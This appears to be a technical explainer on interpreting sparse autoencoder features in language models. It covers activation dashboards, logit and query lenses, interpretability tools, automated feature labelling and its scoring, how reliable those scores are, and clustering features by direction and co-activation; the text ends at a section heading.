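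The feature's position in the model also helps us judge the two labels. Attention has not yet moved any information between tokens, so the feature can respond only to particular tokens, not to the idea of grouping in a sentence. Since context cannot affect the feature, the phrase "in various contexts" adds no information. The labels leave open whether the feature fires only on forms of "cluster" or also on words like "swarm" and "grouping". For most features, one would look for the answer in the activating texts, but this feature can be tested completely by running each of GPT-2's 50,257 tokens through the encoder and seeing which ones activate it.

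The density panel shows how much evidence there is. The prompts contain about 3.1 million tokens, so a density of 0.009% means roughly 280 activations, which is plenty for a feature tied to one family of words. A feature a thousand times rarer would probably not fire at all on this text, so its dashboard would have no examples.

### Strong and weak activations

A dashboard that shows only the strongest examples, such as the top 20, can make a feature look more specific than it is. One feature that Bricken and colleagues studied responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the text they used. Arabic accounts for 98% of the tokens where the feature's activation is above 5, but only 25% of those where it is barely active.

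How much weak activations matter depends on how the feature is used. Bricken and colleagues argue that strong activations deserve the most attention because they change the model's output more, although they can show this properly only for a one-layer model. Most of the Arabic feature's total activation comes from Arabic text, but someone who treated any non-zero activation as a sign of Arabic would be wrong 19% of the time.

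The remedy is to sample from the whole range of activations. *SAE Interprets MoE* (2026) describes a labelling procedure that shows a language model the five contexts where the feature is strongest and five random ones where it is active. Random examples alone would not be enough, because if 90% of a feature's activations are weak, five random picks will include no strong one 59% of the time ($0.9^5$). Sampling from equal intervals of activation strength, as in the 2023 dashboards, guarantees examples at every strength. Quantile sampling instead ranks the activations by strength, divides them into groups with the same number of activations, and draws from each group. It shows more weak activations, which are usually the majority.

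A reader can also find a theme that isn't there. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) object that activation-based methods rest on the assumption that every feature has a meaning, when some features may play a role in the SAE's calculation without having a describable subject. A simple safeguard is to let the reader answer "no hypothesis". Bricken and colleagues allowed this answer when one of them rated 412 activation intervals from 162 features and neurons without knowing which were features and which were neurons. The median interval for features scored 12 out of 14, and intervals with stronger activations fitted the rater's hypothesis better than those with weaker ones.

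Activating texts also don't show where a feature should have fired but did not. The Arabic feature, for example, misses the common prefix "al-", where a different Arabic feature is active instead. To look for such misses, Bricken and colleagues wrote a rule that scores how likely a token is to be in Arabic script, and found a correlation of 0.74 with the feature on about 40 million tokens. For their base64 feature the correlation with a similar rule was only 0.38, which they attribute mainly to the rule also counting hexadecimal strings, which another feature handles. This check works best for things like scripts, which a short program can recognise. It would be hard to write such a rule for a feature about fantasy games.

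### The choice of text

Even a perfect sample of activations reflects only the text it was drawn from. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) reports that neurons in BERT, an early language model from Google, could appear to encode one simple concept while encoding something far more complex. It attributes the illusion partly to common text collections covering only a narrow slice of possible sentences. A neuron that responds to several kinds of sentence will look simple in a collection that contains only one of them.

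Public dashboards differ widely in the amount and kind of text they use. The dashboard for feature 1119 is based on 3.1 million tokens of web text, while Neuronpedia's dashboard for feature 167719, in a Gemma Scope 2 transcoder for the chat version of Gemma 3 27B, is based on 122 million tokens of conversations. Their densities are not directly comparable, because a feature for HTML or for polite requests would fire at different rates on web pages and in chats. Rebuilding a dashboard on a second collection of text would show whether the feature's description still fits.

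A quicker check is to type new text and see where the feature fires. Bloom and Lin tested a GPT-2 feature that promotes girls' names and found that it fires especially strongly on the second half of a name that the model splits in two. In "Carole", which GPT-2 reads as "Car" and "ole", it fires on "ole". It does not fire on "ole" alone, but does fire on "Carol". A list of top examples would show that the feature fires on the second half of split names, but only a test on chosen words would show that this depends on the whole name.

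### What the token lists miss

A list of ten tokens is a small sample of a 50,257-token vocabulary. In layer 8 of GPT-2 small, Bloom and Lin found a feature that seemed, from its list, to promote two-letter capitals after a space. When they plotted the values for the whole vocabulary, they saw that it promotes tokens in capitals generally. Another feature's list had no visible theme, but the full plot showed that the feature favours tokens that do not begin with a space. Bloom and Lin therefore recommend testing the whole distribution against sets of tokens, such as digits or past-tense verbs, although someone has to think of the right set first.

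The lists also cannot distinguish senses of a word. The output matrix has one set of weights for "bug", so the software fault and the insect get the same score. *Sparse Readout Prism* (2026) addresses this by training a second SAE on the output matrix, which splits each token's score into contributions from several features. On a prompt about a programmer who had reproduced a crash, the features that raised "bug" above "insect" mostly concerned software defects.

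The most serious problem is that the logit lens ignores every later layer. Lee, Bang and colleagues (2026), in *Query Lens*, set out what is missing. A small change to the residual stream gets multiplied by $I + J_k$ as it passes through attention or MLP part $k$. Here $I$ is the identity matrix, which carries the change through untouched, and $J_k$ describes how the part's own result responds to it. With two such parts after the feature, the effect on the logits is

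$$W_U^{\top}(I + J_2)(I + J_1)\,d_i = W_U^{\top}(I + J_1 + J_2 + J_2J_1)\,d_i$$

The logit lens keeps only the first term, the direct effect. Each part of the model after the feature doubles the number of terms. Feature 1119 sits before all 24 parts of GPT-2 small, so its formula has about 16.8 million terms. Many of the terms the logit lens leaves out may be tiny, but the dashboard doesn't show which ones matter.

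Lee and colleagues tested how well the lists predict the effects of steering. They steered randomly chosen features on 100 neutral openings such as "Findings show that", noted the 25 tokens that rose most, and counted how many were in the logit lens's top 25. The average overlap was 12.6% for GPT-2 small (about three tokens) and 7.8% for Gemma 3 1B (about two). Both figures are far above the less than 0.1% expected by chance, but the lists still missed most of the promoted tokens. The overlap was lower in earlier layers, as the formula suggests.

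Query Lens, an alternative to the logit lens, includes the later layers. For one early GPT-2 feature, the logit lens listed fragments such as "resil" and "Haram", while Query Lens listed "forestry", "deforestation" and "zoo". The average overlap rose only to 15.2% and 9.3%, so a more readable list is not necessarily accurate. Part of the remaining error may arise because steering makes large changes, while Query Lens calculates the effect of a very small one.

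*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) gives a clear example of a list that describes the input. The top five entries for one feature in layer 8 of Gemma 2 are all forms of "primary", and the feature does fire on that word. Strongly steering it made the model repeat "school", as though the previous word had been "primary". By contrast, steering a feature in layer 22 whose list consisted of forms of "hair" made the model write about hair.

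They then scored 100 random features per layer by how much steering each feature raised the probability of the tokens on its list. Scores were near zero in the first half of the model and rose in the last third. A feature with a low score can still have an effect, as the "primary" feature clearly did, but its list is a poor guide to that effect. It is therefore safer to read the list as a hint about the input in early layers, and to trust it as a prediction about the output only near the end of the model.

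The direct check is to ablate the feature and run the rest of the model. The 2023 dashboards show the result by underlining tokens in blue if the feature helped the model predict them and in red if it made them harder to predict. Ablating the Arabic feature made the model worse at predicting Arabic characters and better at predicting a full stop. Sharkey and colleagues point out, however, that such interventions can take too much compute to run on every feature of a large model.

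Ablating a feature in one context may not show its typical effect. Hoang and Chatterjee (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, ablated the same feature in many contexts and compared the changes in the logits. Few features shifted the output in a consistent direction. Even features with a clear description of their inputs sometimes had weak or unexpected effects. For many features, no single list of tokens could describe the effect of ablation, so a careful dashboard would show that effect in several contexts.

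### The tools

Bricken and colleagues' visualiser covers 90 dictionaries. It has a second view that starts from a text and shows every feature active on each token. It is still a good place to learn to read dashboards, but it only shows features from Anthropic's small one-layer models. Callum McDougall's open library sae_vis reproduced both views for other people's dictionaries. Decode Research's *SAEDashboard* (2024) extends sae_vis to larger jobs by processing features in batches, for example 64 at a time. It writes the result to a web page that anyone can open.

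SAEDashboard works with any dictionary in SAELens, a library for training and loading SAEs. A few lines of code load a published dictionary by name and pass it to SAEDashboard. SAELens does not draw dashboards, but it is useful for checking methods. In April 2026, Neuronpedia announced that SAELens had added SynthSAEBench, a test with 16,000 artificial features. Because the experimenters made these features, they can check directly whether an SAE has recovered them.

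| Tool | Best suited to | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 2023 visualiser | Seeing complete dashboards, with ablation effects | Fixed set of dictionaries for one-layer models |
| sae_vis | Dashboards for one's own dictionary, by feature or by prompt | Less suited to very large dictionaries |
| *SAEDashboard* | Many dashboards for any SAELens dictionary | Needs code and computing power; shows cross-layer transcoders one layer at a time |
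| SAELens | Training and loading dictionaries | No dashboards of its own |
| Neuronpedia | Browsing, searching and testing published features | Readers depend on the text and labels already chosen for each dashboard |

Like Anthropic's visualiser, Neuronpedia needs no programming, but it covers many more models. Johnny Lin started it in 2023 as a reference for the neurons of GPT-2 small, and its focus moved to SAEs in early 2024. Lin released the code in March 2025 (*Neuronpedia is Now Open Source*, Lin 2025), when the site covered 11 models and held more than 3 billion activations. Anyone can now run a private copy with their own model and dictionary. The public site now covers 40 models and holds more than five terabytes of data.

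Users can search more than 50 million features and other directions in two ways. One compares the query with the features' labels, so it will miss a feature with a bad label. The other avoids that problem by running the user's text through a model and returning the features that activate most strongly. Each dashboard has a box for live tests. A steering page lets users amplify a feature and read what the model writes, with control over strength, temperature (the randomness of the output) and random seed. Programs can do all of this through an interface that dates from March 2024 and has Python and TypeScript libraries. Researchers who need a whole dictionary can download its activations and labels.

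Neuronpedia has to run the language models itself to offer live tests and steering. Since August 2026 it has used new software for this, which Lin's *Introducing: interp-engine* (2026) describes as over 40 times faster than the widely used Transformers library on large models such as DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The software can read and change activations at 34 standard points in a model, and its speed allowed the site to host larger models and raise its usage limits.

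In November 2026, Neuronpedia added 8.6 million neurons, along with 1.3 million explanations from its community. The same update added *ICA Lens*, which uses independent component analysis, a classical statistical method, to look for meaningful directions without a trained SAE. Readers can now compare neurons, SAE features and these directions on one site.

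## Labelling features automatically and scoring the labels

Language models write most feature labels. The usual method comes from OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023). A program collects texts that activate a unit, and a language model describes what they have in common. That description is the label, and it is scored on how well a model can use it to predict the unit's activations. Bills and colleagues used GPT-4 to label all 307,200 neurons in a GPT-2 model. Just over 1,000 of the labels, about 0.3%, scored at least 0.8 out of 1, and the vast majority scored poorly.

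*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen et al., 2024) adapted the method to SAEs. The SAE features scored much higher than neurons, even when the comparison included only the most active neurons on each token.

### From examples to a label

Paulo and colleagues ran 10 million tokens of web text through each model. For each feature they took 40 passages of 32 tokens, marked the activating tokens, and listed the activation strengths after each passage. Llama 3.1 70B then wrote a short description of the pattern. They estimated the cost at $200 for a million features.

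Some features are too rare to label this way. In a dictionary of about 131,000 features for Gemma 2 9B, 15% never fired in the 10 million tokens, and 30% fired no more than 200 times. With text closer to the SAE's training data, these shares fell to 1% and 15%. Passages of 32 tokens are also too short to show what a feature represents if the feature depends on a longer stretch of text.

Labels based only on the passages with the strongest activations were concise and specific but often failed to describe weaker activations. Labels based on passages from the whole range of activations covered more cases and scored better on average, though some were too vague to be useful. Other changes mattered less than the choice of passages. EleutherAI, the research group behind this pipeline, reported in July 2024 that asking the model to reason step by step tended to make labels vaguer. Paulo and colleagues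 found that labels by Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about as well as Llama's, and both were similar to labels written by a person.

### Simulation, detection and fuzzing

Bills and colleagues scored labels by simulation. A language model uses the label to predict the feature's activation on every token of a text. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations. This method takes a lot of computing and can give high scores to labels that are too broad.

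EleutherAI gives the example of a feature that fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word *stop*" is too broad, and "*stop* after *don't*" is too narrow. A model simulating the feature from the broad label would predict activation on every "stop". The label could still score highly, because simulation tests traditionally use mostly texts that activate the feature, and in those texts "stop" usually follows "don't" or "won't".

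Paulo and colleagues instead treat a label as a yes-or-no classifier, since a feature is inactive on almost all text. In detection, the scoring model is given whole passages and predicts which ones activate the feature. In fuzzing, it is given passages with some tokens marked and predicts whether the marked tokens are the ones that activate the feature. A label that describes the right words but not the right context can score well on fuzzing and worse on detection, so Paulo and colleagues recommend using both. They also tried two simpler scores. The embedding score measures how similar the label's vector is to a passage's, and surprisal measures how much the label helps a model predict the passage.

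| Score | Estimated cost per 100,000 features | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | $3,600 or $18,700 | 0.60 |
| Fuzzing | $676 | 0.69 |
| Detection | $588 | 0.59 |
| Surprisal | No estimate | 0.34 |
| Embedding | About $50 | 0.32 |

The costs assume 100 passages per feature and, except for the embedding score, Llama 70B as the scoring model. Simulation costs the higher amount if the model's provider does not reveal the probabilities of prompt tokens. At these prices, scoring a million labels by detection costs almost 30 times as much as writing them. The human ratings cover only 81 labels, so the difference between fuzzing and detection may be due to chance. EleutherAI had also found a serious weakness in fuzzing. The scoring model failed to recognise passages with the wrong tokens marked, even though the program had picked those tokens at random.

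### Scoring the effect on output

All of these scores concern the texts that activate a feature. To score a label for the feature's effect, Paulo and colleagues steer the feature, let the model write, and check whether the label fits the result better than it fits ordinary output:

$$S = \mathbb{E}\left[\log p(z \mid \text{steered text})\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[\log p(z \mid \text{normal text})\right]$$

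Here $z$ is the label, and $p$ is the probability that a scoring model assigns to it after reading the text. Very strong steering can make a model repeat one word, which is easy to describe whatever the feature is. Features are therefore compared only at the same steering strength, measured by how far steering shifts the model's next-token probabilities.

They tested this at layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B. Labels for a trained SAE's features scored higher than labels for an untrained SAE's features or labels assigned to the wrong features. One feature made the model write words about reputation, although its label had a detection score of only 0.6. Across features, the intervention score had a slight negative correlation with the fuzzing score. A poor detection or fuzzing score is therefore weak evidence that a feature has no describable role, since its role may be easier to see in the model's output.

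EleutherAI found a similar case in Pythia. One feature fired on assorted function words and punctuation marks, in which Llama could find little pattern. When shown that the feature promotes "her", "she" and "herself", Llama revised its label to mention female pronouns.

### Rare features and false alarms

Detection and fuzzing tests usually contain a far higher share of activating texts than ordinary text does. Paulo and colleagues compared labelling methods using 100 activating and 100 non-activating passages per feature. Suppose a scoring model, given a label, recognises 90% of the activating texts and correctly rejects 95% of the others. On this balanced test it picks out 90 activating texts and 5 others, so about 95% of the texts it picks out activate the feature.

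Now suppose the feature is active on only 0.5% of ordinary texts. Out of 100,000 texts, 500 activate the feature and the model finds 450 of them. But it also picks out 5% of the other 99,500, which is 4,975 false alarms. The share of its predicted hits that are right is

$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.005}{0.9 \times 0.005 + 0.05 \times 0.995} \approx 0.083$$

or about 8%. Many features are rarer still. The "cluster" feature in GPT-2 fires on 0.009% of tokens, so it can be active in at most 0.3% of 32-token passages.

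When the feature fires, its label fits the text 90% of the time, but the feature is inactive on 92% of the texts that fit the label. This is a problem for anyone who uses the label to predict when the feature will fire. Such use is common, for example when a researcher searches for "deception" and assumes that the features found will fire whenever a model deceives someone.

The false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.45% for half of the predicted hits to be right. A test with 100 non-activating texts is too small to check this. A label with a 3% false-alarm rate would get through such a test without a false alarm about one time in twenty, yet only 13% of its predicted hits in ordinary text would be right. Ruling out a rate above 0.45% with 95% confidence would take about 670 non-activating texts and no false alarms. This would require a lot of computation for a whole dictionary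 but would be practical for the few features that a study relies on.

### Searching for counterexamples

Even a larger test can miss labels that are too broad if it draws the non-activating texts at random. Few random passages contain the word "stop", so the broad label for the "don't stop" feature would produce hardly any false alarms. Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025), in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, therefore look for close negatives, which are sentences that resemble the activating ones but don't activate the feature, such as "Please stop here". They report that existing labels tend to be too broad and to fail to reflect when a feature has several meanings, and that close negatives are better at exposing these faults.

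They also wrote each label in a structured format with separate components and used a tree-based procedure to revise it over several rounds. Both changes improved the labels. Revising labels goes back to the original work on neurons, where GPT-4's labels improved when it proposed possible counterexamples and then revised the label using the neuron's real activations.

EleutherAI suggested also taking close negatives from texts that activate features with similar decoder directions. This should be especially useful for wide dictionaries, where one feature has often split into several. For example, the label "base64 text" fits all three base64 features that Bricken and colleagues found, but testing the label on random text would not reveal that it fails to tell them apart.

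Scores on close negatives mean something different from ordinary detection scores. They show how well a label distinguishes text that activates the feature from similar text that doesn't, but not how often the label would be wrong in ordinary text, because the test deliberately over-represents hard cases. A labelling method may also look worse than another only because it was tested on harder cases.

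Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) extend the approach to features that supposedly represent reasoning. Their mathematical analysis suggests that a sparsity penalty can favour stable cues that accompany a behaviour over the more varied behaviour itself. A feature that fires on reasoning might therefore be responding to phrases common in reasoning, not to the reasoning itself. To check, they insert tokens from such phrases into other text and have a language model construct counterexamples.

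### Newer labelling methods

Three recent methods go further than asking a model to summarise a list of texts. Evaluations of two of them rely heavily on generative accuracy, which is the share of new texts, written by a language model from the label alone, that activate the feature.

*SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025) has GPT-5 run experiments before deciding on a label. GPT-5 reads the ten examples that activate the feature most strongly, proposes four explanations, and writes test sentences for each. After seeing the feature's activations on those sentences, it accepts, rejects or revises each explanation. It can accept more than one, which suits features with several meanings. Neuronpedia's label for one feature in Qwen3-4B described English negative contractions with "n't". SAGE tested "won't" and "don't", got no activation, and narrowed the label to "can't".

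Han and colleagues compared SAGE with Neuronpedia's one-step method, using GPT-5 and the same examples for both. On average across four layers in each of three models, SAGE raised generative accuracy from 0.30 to 0.59, but the simulation score only from 0.64 to 0.71. The large gain in generative accuracy is partly to be expected, because SAGE revises its labels by writing sentences and checking whether they activate the feature, which is very close to the generative test. The comparison covers only 10 features per layer, or 120 in all. SAGE also uses many more tokens, at least 26,500 per turn, whereas EleutherAI's one-step prompt used about 1,000.

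*SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to label features without seeing any activating texts. The labelling model is the chat version of the model under study, with a feature's decoder direction added to its residual stream at a placeholder token. It first learns to reproduce Neuronpedia's labels. It then writes several candidate labels for each feature in a new set, and another language model writes texts from each candidate. A candidate's score is the feature's highest activation on those texts. Two rounds of further training teach the labelling model to prefer higher-scoring labels.

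On two layers in each of three models, SAEExplainer's generative accuracy was 10 to 27 percentage points above that of Neuronpedia's default labels, which come from GPT-4o mini. Much of this lead came from the weakness of GPT-4o mini, as the lead was 3 to 9 points over the better of GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which also label features on Neuronpedia. SAEExplainer also gave similar labels to unrelated features less often, scoring 3.7% on He and colleagues' measure of such collisions, compared with 6.7% for Claude's labels and 15.9% for the default ones. Collisions make a map less useful, because a reader would learn very little from dozens of points labelled "technical terms".

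Because the score is the single highest activation, training may favour labels that name a strong trigger over labels that cover everything the feature responds to. One SAEExplainer label concerned the programming language Dart and listed several of its terms. A text written from this label used most of those terms in one sentence and reached an activation of 135.5, far above the highest value on Neuronpedia, 80.6. This confirms that the feature responds to Dart but reveals little about its usual activations, although He and colleagues take such results as evidence of the method's quality.

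*SAEVerbalizer* (Meng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) also generates labels from decoder directions. It uses a simpler training method, in which a Gemma 3 model learns from up to 48,000 Neuronpedia labels that passed a quality filter, with no reward based on activations. The trained model can label a new dictionary for the same layer without running any text through the model under study. Its labels agreed with Neuronpedia's for 64% of a broad sample of features from a 65,000-feature dictionary not used in training.

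Agreement was 52% on a similar sample for the dictionary used in training, at layer 16 of Gemma 3 27B, compared with under 2% for the same model without the training. Agreement fell in later layers, to 27% at layer 53 with half as much training data. Meng and colleagues did not compare their method directly with SAEExplainer because the two studies used different models and dictionaries and, as far as they knew, SAEExplainer's trained models were not public.

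Agreement with Neuronpedia is also an imperfect measure of quality. The test features all had labels that passed the filter, so they were probably easier to label than average. A label that differs from Neuronpedia's is not always wrong. For one feature, Neuronpedia's label was "lasting, enduring, eternal states" and SAEVerbalizer's was "forever". The feature consistently activated most strongly on the word "forever", so SAEVerbalizer's label is arguably better.

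### How stable the scores are

A score may also change when nothing about the feature has changed. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, scored features from Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B repeatedly, changing one part of the procedure at a time. They measured reliability as the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between features:

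$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

A value near 1 means each feature keeps roughly the same score. Van der Ben and colleagues call anything below 0.5 poor. The table gives their estimates for Pythia first and Apertus second. Sampling error can push an estimate slightly below zero.

| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
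|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice of activating examples | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 |
| Collection of text | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 |
| Model that wrote the label | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 |
| Wording of the label | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 |

Scores can legitimately change with the text, since a feature for computer code rarely activates on Wikipedia. But reliability was also poor between two general collections of web text, and a new random choice of examples should make no difference. Fuzzing scores, which agreed best with human raters in the earlier study, changed a lot even when a label was only reworded.

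Average scores were much steadier. On Pythia, mean detection scores stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four collections of text. An average over hundreds of features can therefore describe a dictionary fairly well. However, the ten best features by detection or simulation on one draw of examples overlapped with the ten best on another about as much as chance would predict. Small differences between dictionaries also need careful interpretation, because these choices caused more variation in scores than the type of SAE did.

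Averaging several draws would make a single feature's score more reliable. If the draws are independent, the average of $n$ draws has reliability $n\rho/(1+(n-1)\rho)$, where $\rho$ is the reliability of one draw. Detection scores would need five draws on Pythia and 14 on Apertus to reach a reliability of even 0.5.

A high detection score means that people can predict from the label roughly when the feature fires, on texts like those in the test. It does not show whether the feature matters to the model, and more draws would not change that. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports an interpretability score of 0.87 for dictionaries with partly random features, close to the 0.90 for fully trained ones.

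## Clustering a dictionary by direction and by co-activation

Even when every feature in a dictionary has a good label, the features are in arbitrary order, so someone who finds one for Python code cannot tell from its number which of the other 16,383 are related to it. Clustering algorithms group features by pairwise similarity, which researchers mostly measure in two ways. They compare the features' decoder directions, which shows whether the features add similar vectors to the activation, or they count how often the features fire on the same text. Two features can be very similar by one measure and not at all similar by the other, so a cluster is hard to interpret without knowing which measure produced it.

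### The steps

Clustering starts with filtering out dead, very rare and very dense features. Dead features have no activations to compare, and very rare ones have too few. For example, two features that each fired once, in the same document, would get a perfect co-activation score. Very dense features fire alongside everything. *From Token Lists to Graph Motifs* (Fernandez-Boullon, Magarinos-Docampo and Perez-Robles, 2026) kept 2,048 of the 24,576 features in a GPT-2 small dictionary, all of them active on between 0.1% and 98% of tokens. A map made with this filter would omit any feature as rare as the "cluster" feature in GPT-2, which fires on 0.009% of tokens.

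The researcher then chooses a similarity measure and computes it for every pair of features. The results form an affinity matrix, which has one row and one column per feature. For 16,384 features, the matrix has 268 million entries and takes up about a gigabyte. For 262,144 features it would take up 275 gigabytes, so for large dictionaries researchers store only the strongest pairs or each feature's nearest neighbours.

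Next, an algorithm uses the matrix to group the features into clusters. The researcher has to set either the number of clusters or how dense a cluster must be. Finally, a person or a language model reads some of the features in some of the clusters. Those clusters should be chosen at random, because a dictionary with a thousand clusters will almost certainly contain a few attractive ones.

The same steps work for neurons. A neuron's direction is the fixed vector it adds to the residual stream. Measuring co-activation requires a threshold, since few neurons are ever exactly zero, and counting the pairs takes much more computation. A token with 41 active features gives 820 pairs, while a token with 4,600 active neurons in one layer, roughly the number the largest Gemma 3 model needed, gives more than 10 million.

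### Three algorithms

**k-means** needs the number of clusters, $K$, in advance. It places $K$ centres at random, assigns each point to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats the last two steps until nothing changes. This reduces the total squared distance

$$\sum_i \|x_i - \mu_{c(i)}\|^2$$

where $\mu_{c(i)}$ is the centre of the cluster that contains point $i$. For decoder directions of length one, the squared distance between two points is $2 - 2\cos\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle between them, so nearby points are the ones with similar directions. The method works best when the groups are compact and of similar size. It always returns $K$ clusters, even from a cloud of points with no groups in it, and a different random start can give a different answer.

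**Spectral clustering** works from the affinity matrix alone, so it suits co-activation, where features have no coordinates. It treats features as the nodes of a network and the affinities $A_{ij}$ as the strengths of the links. It then gives each feature a few coordinates $y_i$ that make

$$\sum_{i,j} A_{ij}\,\|y_i - y_j\|^2$$

as small as possible, under constraints that stop all the features from landing on one spot. Strongly linked features end up close together, and k-means on the new coordinates produces the clusters. In effect, the method cuts the network where the links are weak. It can find long or irregular groups that k-means would break up, but it still needs the number of clusters, and it also puts every feature in one. Most implementations expect affinities of zero or more, so researchers have to adjust any negative values first.

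**HDBSCAN** groups points that lie in dense regions. It estimates the density around each point from the distance to its $k$-th nearest neighbour, then gradually raises the required density and records how the groups shrink, split and disappear. It keeps the groups that last over a wide range of densities and labels the remaining points as noise. The researcher sets a minimum cluster size instead of a number of clusters. The method assumes that sparser regions separate the clusters. This is a demanding assumption for directions in hundreds or thousands of dimensions, where most pairs are about equally far apart.

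### Similarity of direction

The usual measure of direction is the cosine similarity of two decoder directions,

$$\cos(d_i, d_j) = \frac{d_i \cdot d_j}{\|d_i\|\,\|d_j\|}$$

which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle and −1 for opposite directions. It needs only the SAE's weights and no text, so it is cheap and does not depend on anyone's choice of documents.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, argue against comparing features by their encoder weights instead of their decoder directions. A model's activations all lie near a common average direction. If a feature's encoder weights pointed that way too, the feature would fire on nearly everything, so training pushes them almost to a right angle with the average. The encoder weights therefore determine when a feature fires, while the decoder direction is what the feature adds. Zhang and Wang also found that features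 with more similar decoder directions tended to have more similar labels, though the rank correlation was moderate, at 0.42.

Zhang and Wang describe one pair in detail, from a dictionary of about 65,000 features for Pythia-160M. One feature fires on "the", and the other on possessives such as "whose". Their directions have a cosine of 0.74, which most methods would treat as very close. However, in the sample of text they fired 316 and 57 times, and on the same token only 7 times. Zhang and Wang then added each direction to the model in places where neither feature was active. Both additions raised the score of the same test token, and their overall effects on the output were very similar, with a cosine of 0.94. Direction therefore captures the pair's shared effect on the output, while co-activation captures the difference in the contexts where the two features fire.

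Among pairs of features with closely aligned directions, 21.5% fired in largely separate places, and in another 15.3% one feature's activations fell largely within the other's. According to *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025), a dictionary can tolerate closely aligned features as long as they do not fire on the same input.

A feature's direction can also reflect how many different tokens it fires on, rather than its subject matter. Gao and colleagues looked for groups among encoder vectors and found that about a quarter of the features lay mostly in a subspace with a quarter of the dimensions. These features shared no topic, but each fired on fewer than 100 different vocabulary tokens, while some features in the larger group fired on up to 1,000.

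A simple way to use cosines is to link every pair of directions whose cosine reaches a threshold and call each connected set a cluster. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) does this for a Mistral-7B dictionary, with a threshold of 0.5. Chaining can put very different directions in the same cluster. For example, three directions in a plane at 0, 60 and 120 degrees all join one cluster because each neighbouring pair has a cosine of exactly 0.5, although the first and last have a cosine of −0.5.

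The same paper counts the dimensions needed to capture 80% of the variance within each cluster of more than three features. The median cluster had 1.67 features per dimension in Mistral-7B and 2.18 in GPT-2, where the clusters came from spectral clustering. The paper presents this as a sign that several features share one small space. The Mistral figure is weak evidence for that, because four to six mutually orthogonal directions would have 1.25 to 1.5 features per dimension.

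### Five measures of co-activation

To measure co-activation, a researcher first chooses the window of text within which two features count as firing together. Features for Monday and Tuesday rarely fire on the same token but often fire in the same paragraph. Short windows therefore group features that describe the same word, while long windows group features that share a topic.

Suppose feature A fires in $n_A$ of $N$ blocks of text, feature B in $n_B$, both in $n_{AB}$, and neither in $n_0$. The table gives five measures and their values when $N$ is 10,000, A fires in 200 blocks and B fires in 100. In the third column, both fire in 80 blocks. In the last, both fire in only 2, the number expected by chance if the features are unrelated ($10{,}000 \times 0.02 \times 0.01$).

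| Measure | Formula | Both in 80 blocks | Both in 2 blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jaccard | $\dfrac{n_{AB}}{n_A + n_B - n_{AB}}$ | 0.36 | 0.01 |
| Dice | $\dfrac{2\,n_{AB}}{n_A + n_B}$ | 0.53 | 0.01 |
| Overlap | $\dfrac{n_{AB}}{\min(n_A, n_B)}$ | 0.80 | 0.02 |
| Simple matching | $\dfrac{n_{AB} + n_0}{N}$ | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Phi | $\dfrac{N n_{AB} - n_A n_B}{\sqrt{n_A (N - n_A)\, n_B (N - n_B)}}$ | 0.56 | 0 |

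Simple matching is nearly useless here because it counts blocks where both features are inactive as agreement. Sparse features are inactive in almost every block, so related and unrelated pairs both score close to 1.

Phi is the ordinary correlation between two yes-or-no variables. Its numerator compares the number of shared blocks with the number expected by chance, so phi is exactly zero in the last column. The overlap coefficient doesn't correct for chance. A feature that fires in 9,000 of the 10,000 blocks would share about 90 with an unrelated feature that fires in 100, giving an overlap coefficient of about 0.90 and a phi of about 0.

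Overlap is better than phi at showing when one feature is a special case of another. If B fired only where A does, the overlap would be 1, but phi would reach only 0.70 because A fires twice as often. The more the two frequencies differ, the lower the maximum possible phi. Phi could therefore be low for a broad cooking feature and a rare olive oil feature, even if the olive oil feature never fired without the cooking feature.

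Co-activation can also miss features that a person would obviously group together. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) describes families in which several specific features each fire with a general one but rarely with one another. Suppose a parent feature fires in 300 of 10,000 blocks, and three children each fire in a different 100 of those 300. Each child has a phi of 0.57 with the parent and slightly below zero with the other children. The children are connected only through the parent, so a filter that removed the parent for being too dense would leave them ungrouped. The paper finds families by following links from parent to child instead of dividing the dictionary into separate groups, so one feature can belong to several families.

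All five measures compare one pair of features at a time, so two features can appear linked only because a third drives both. Statistical models such as Ising couplings are meant to remove these indirect links.

The choice of similarity measure can matter more than the choice of clustering algorithm. Fernandez-Boullon and colleagues ran k-means with ten clusters on their 2,048 features three times, comparing features first by decoder direction, then by counts of the tokens near each feature's strong activations, and then by networks showing which of those tokens appear together. To score the clusters, they gave each feature a type (symbols, letters, digits or mixed) and computed purity, the share of features whose type matches the most common one in their cluster. Purity was 0.854 for token counts, 0.760 for networks and 0.754 for directions.

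The direction-based clusters' overall purity of 0.754 is probably no better than the score for a single cluster holding every feature. None of the ten clusters consisted mainly of letter features, and the clusters dominated by symbols also had a purity of 0.754. This suggests that symbols were the most common type in all ten, in which case 0.754 is the share of symbol features in the sample. Clustering by token counts had an advantage because the feature types came from the same tokens. The result shows only that direction sorts features by something other than the kind of character they fire on, not that it is a bad measure.

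### Direction and co-activation compared in one dictionary

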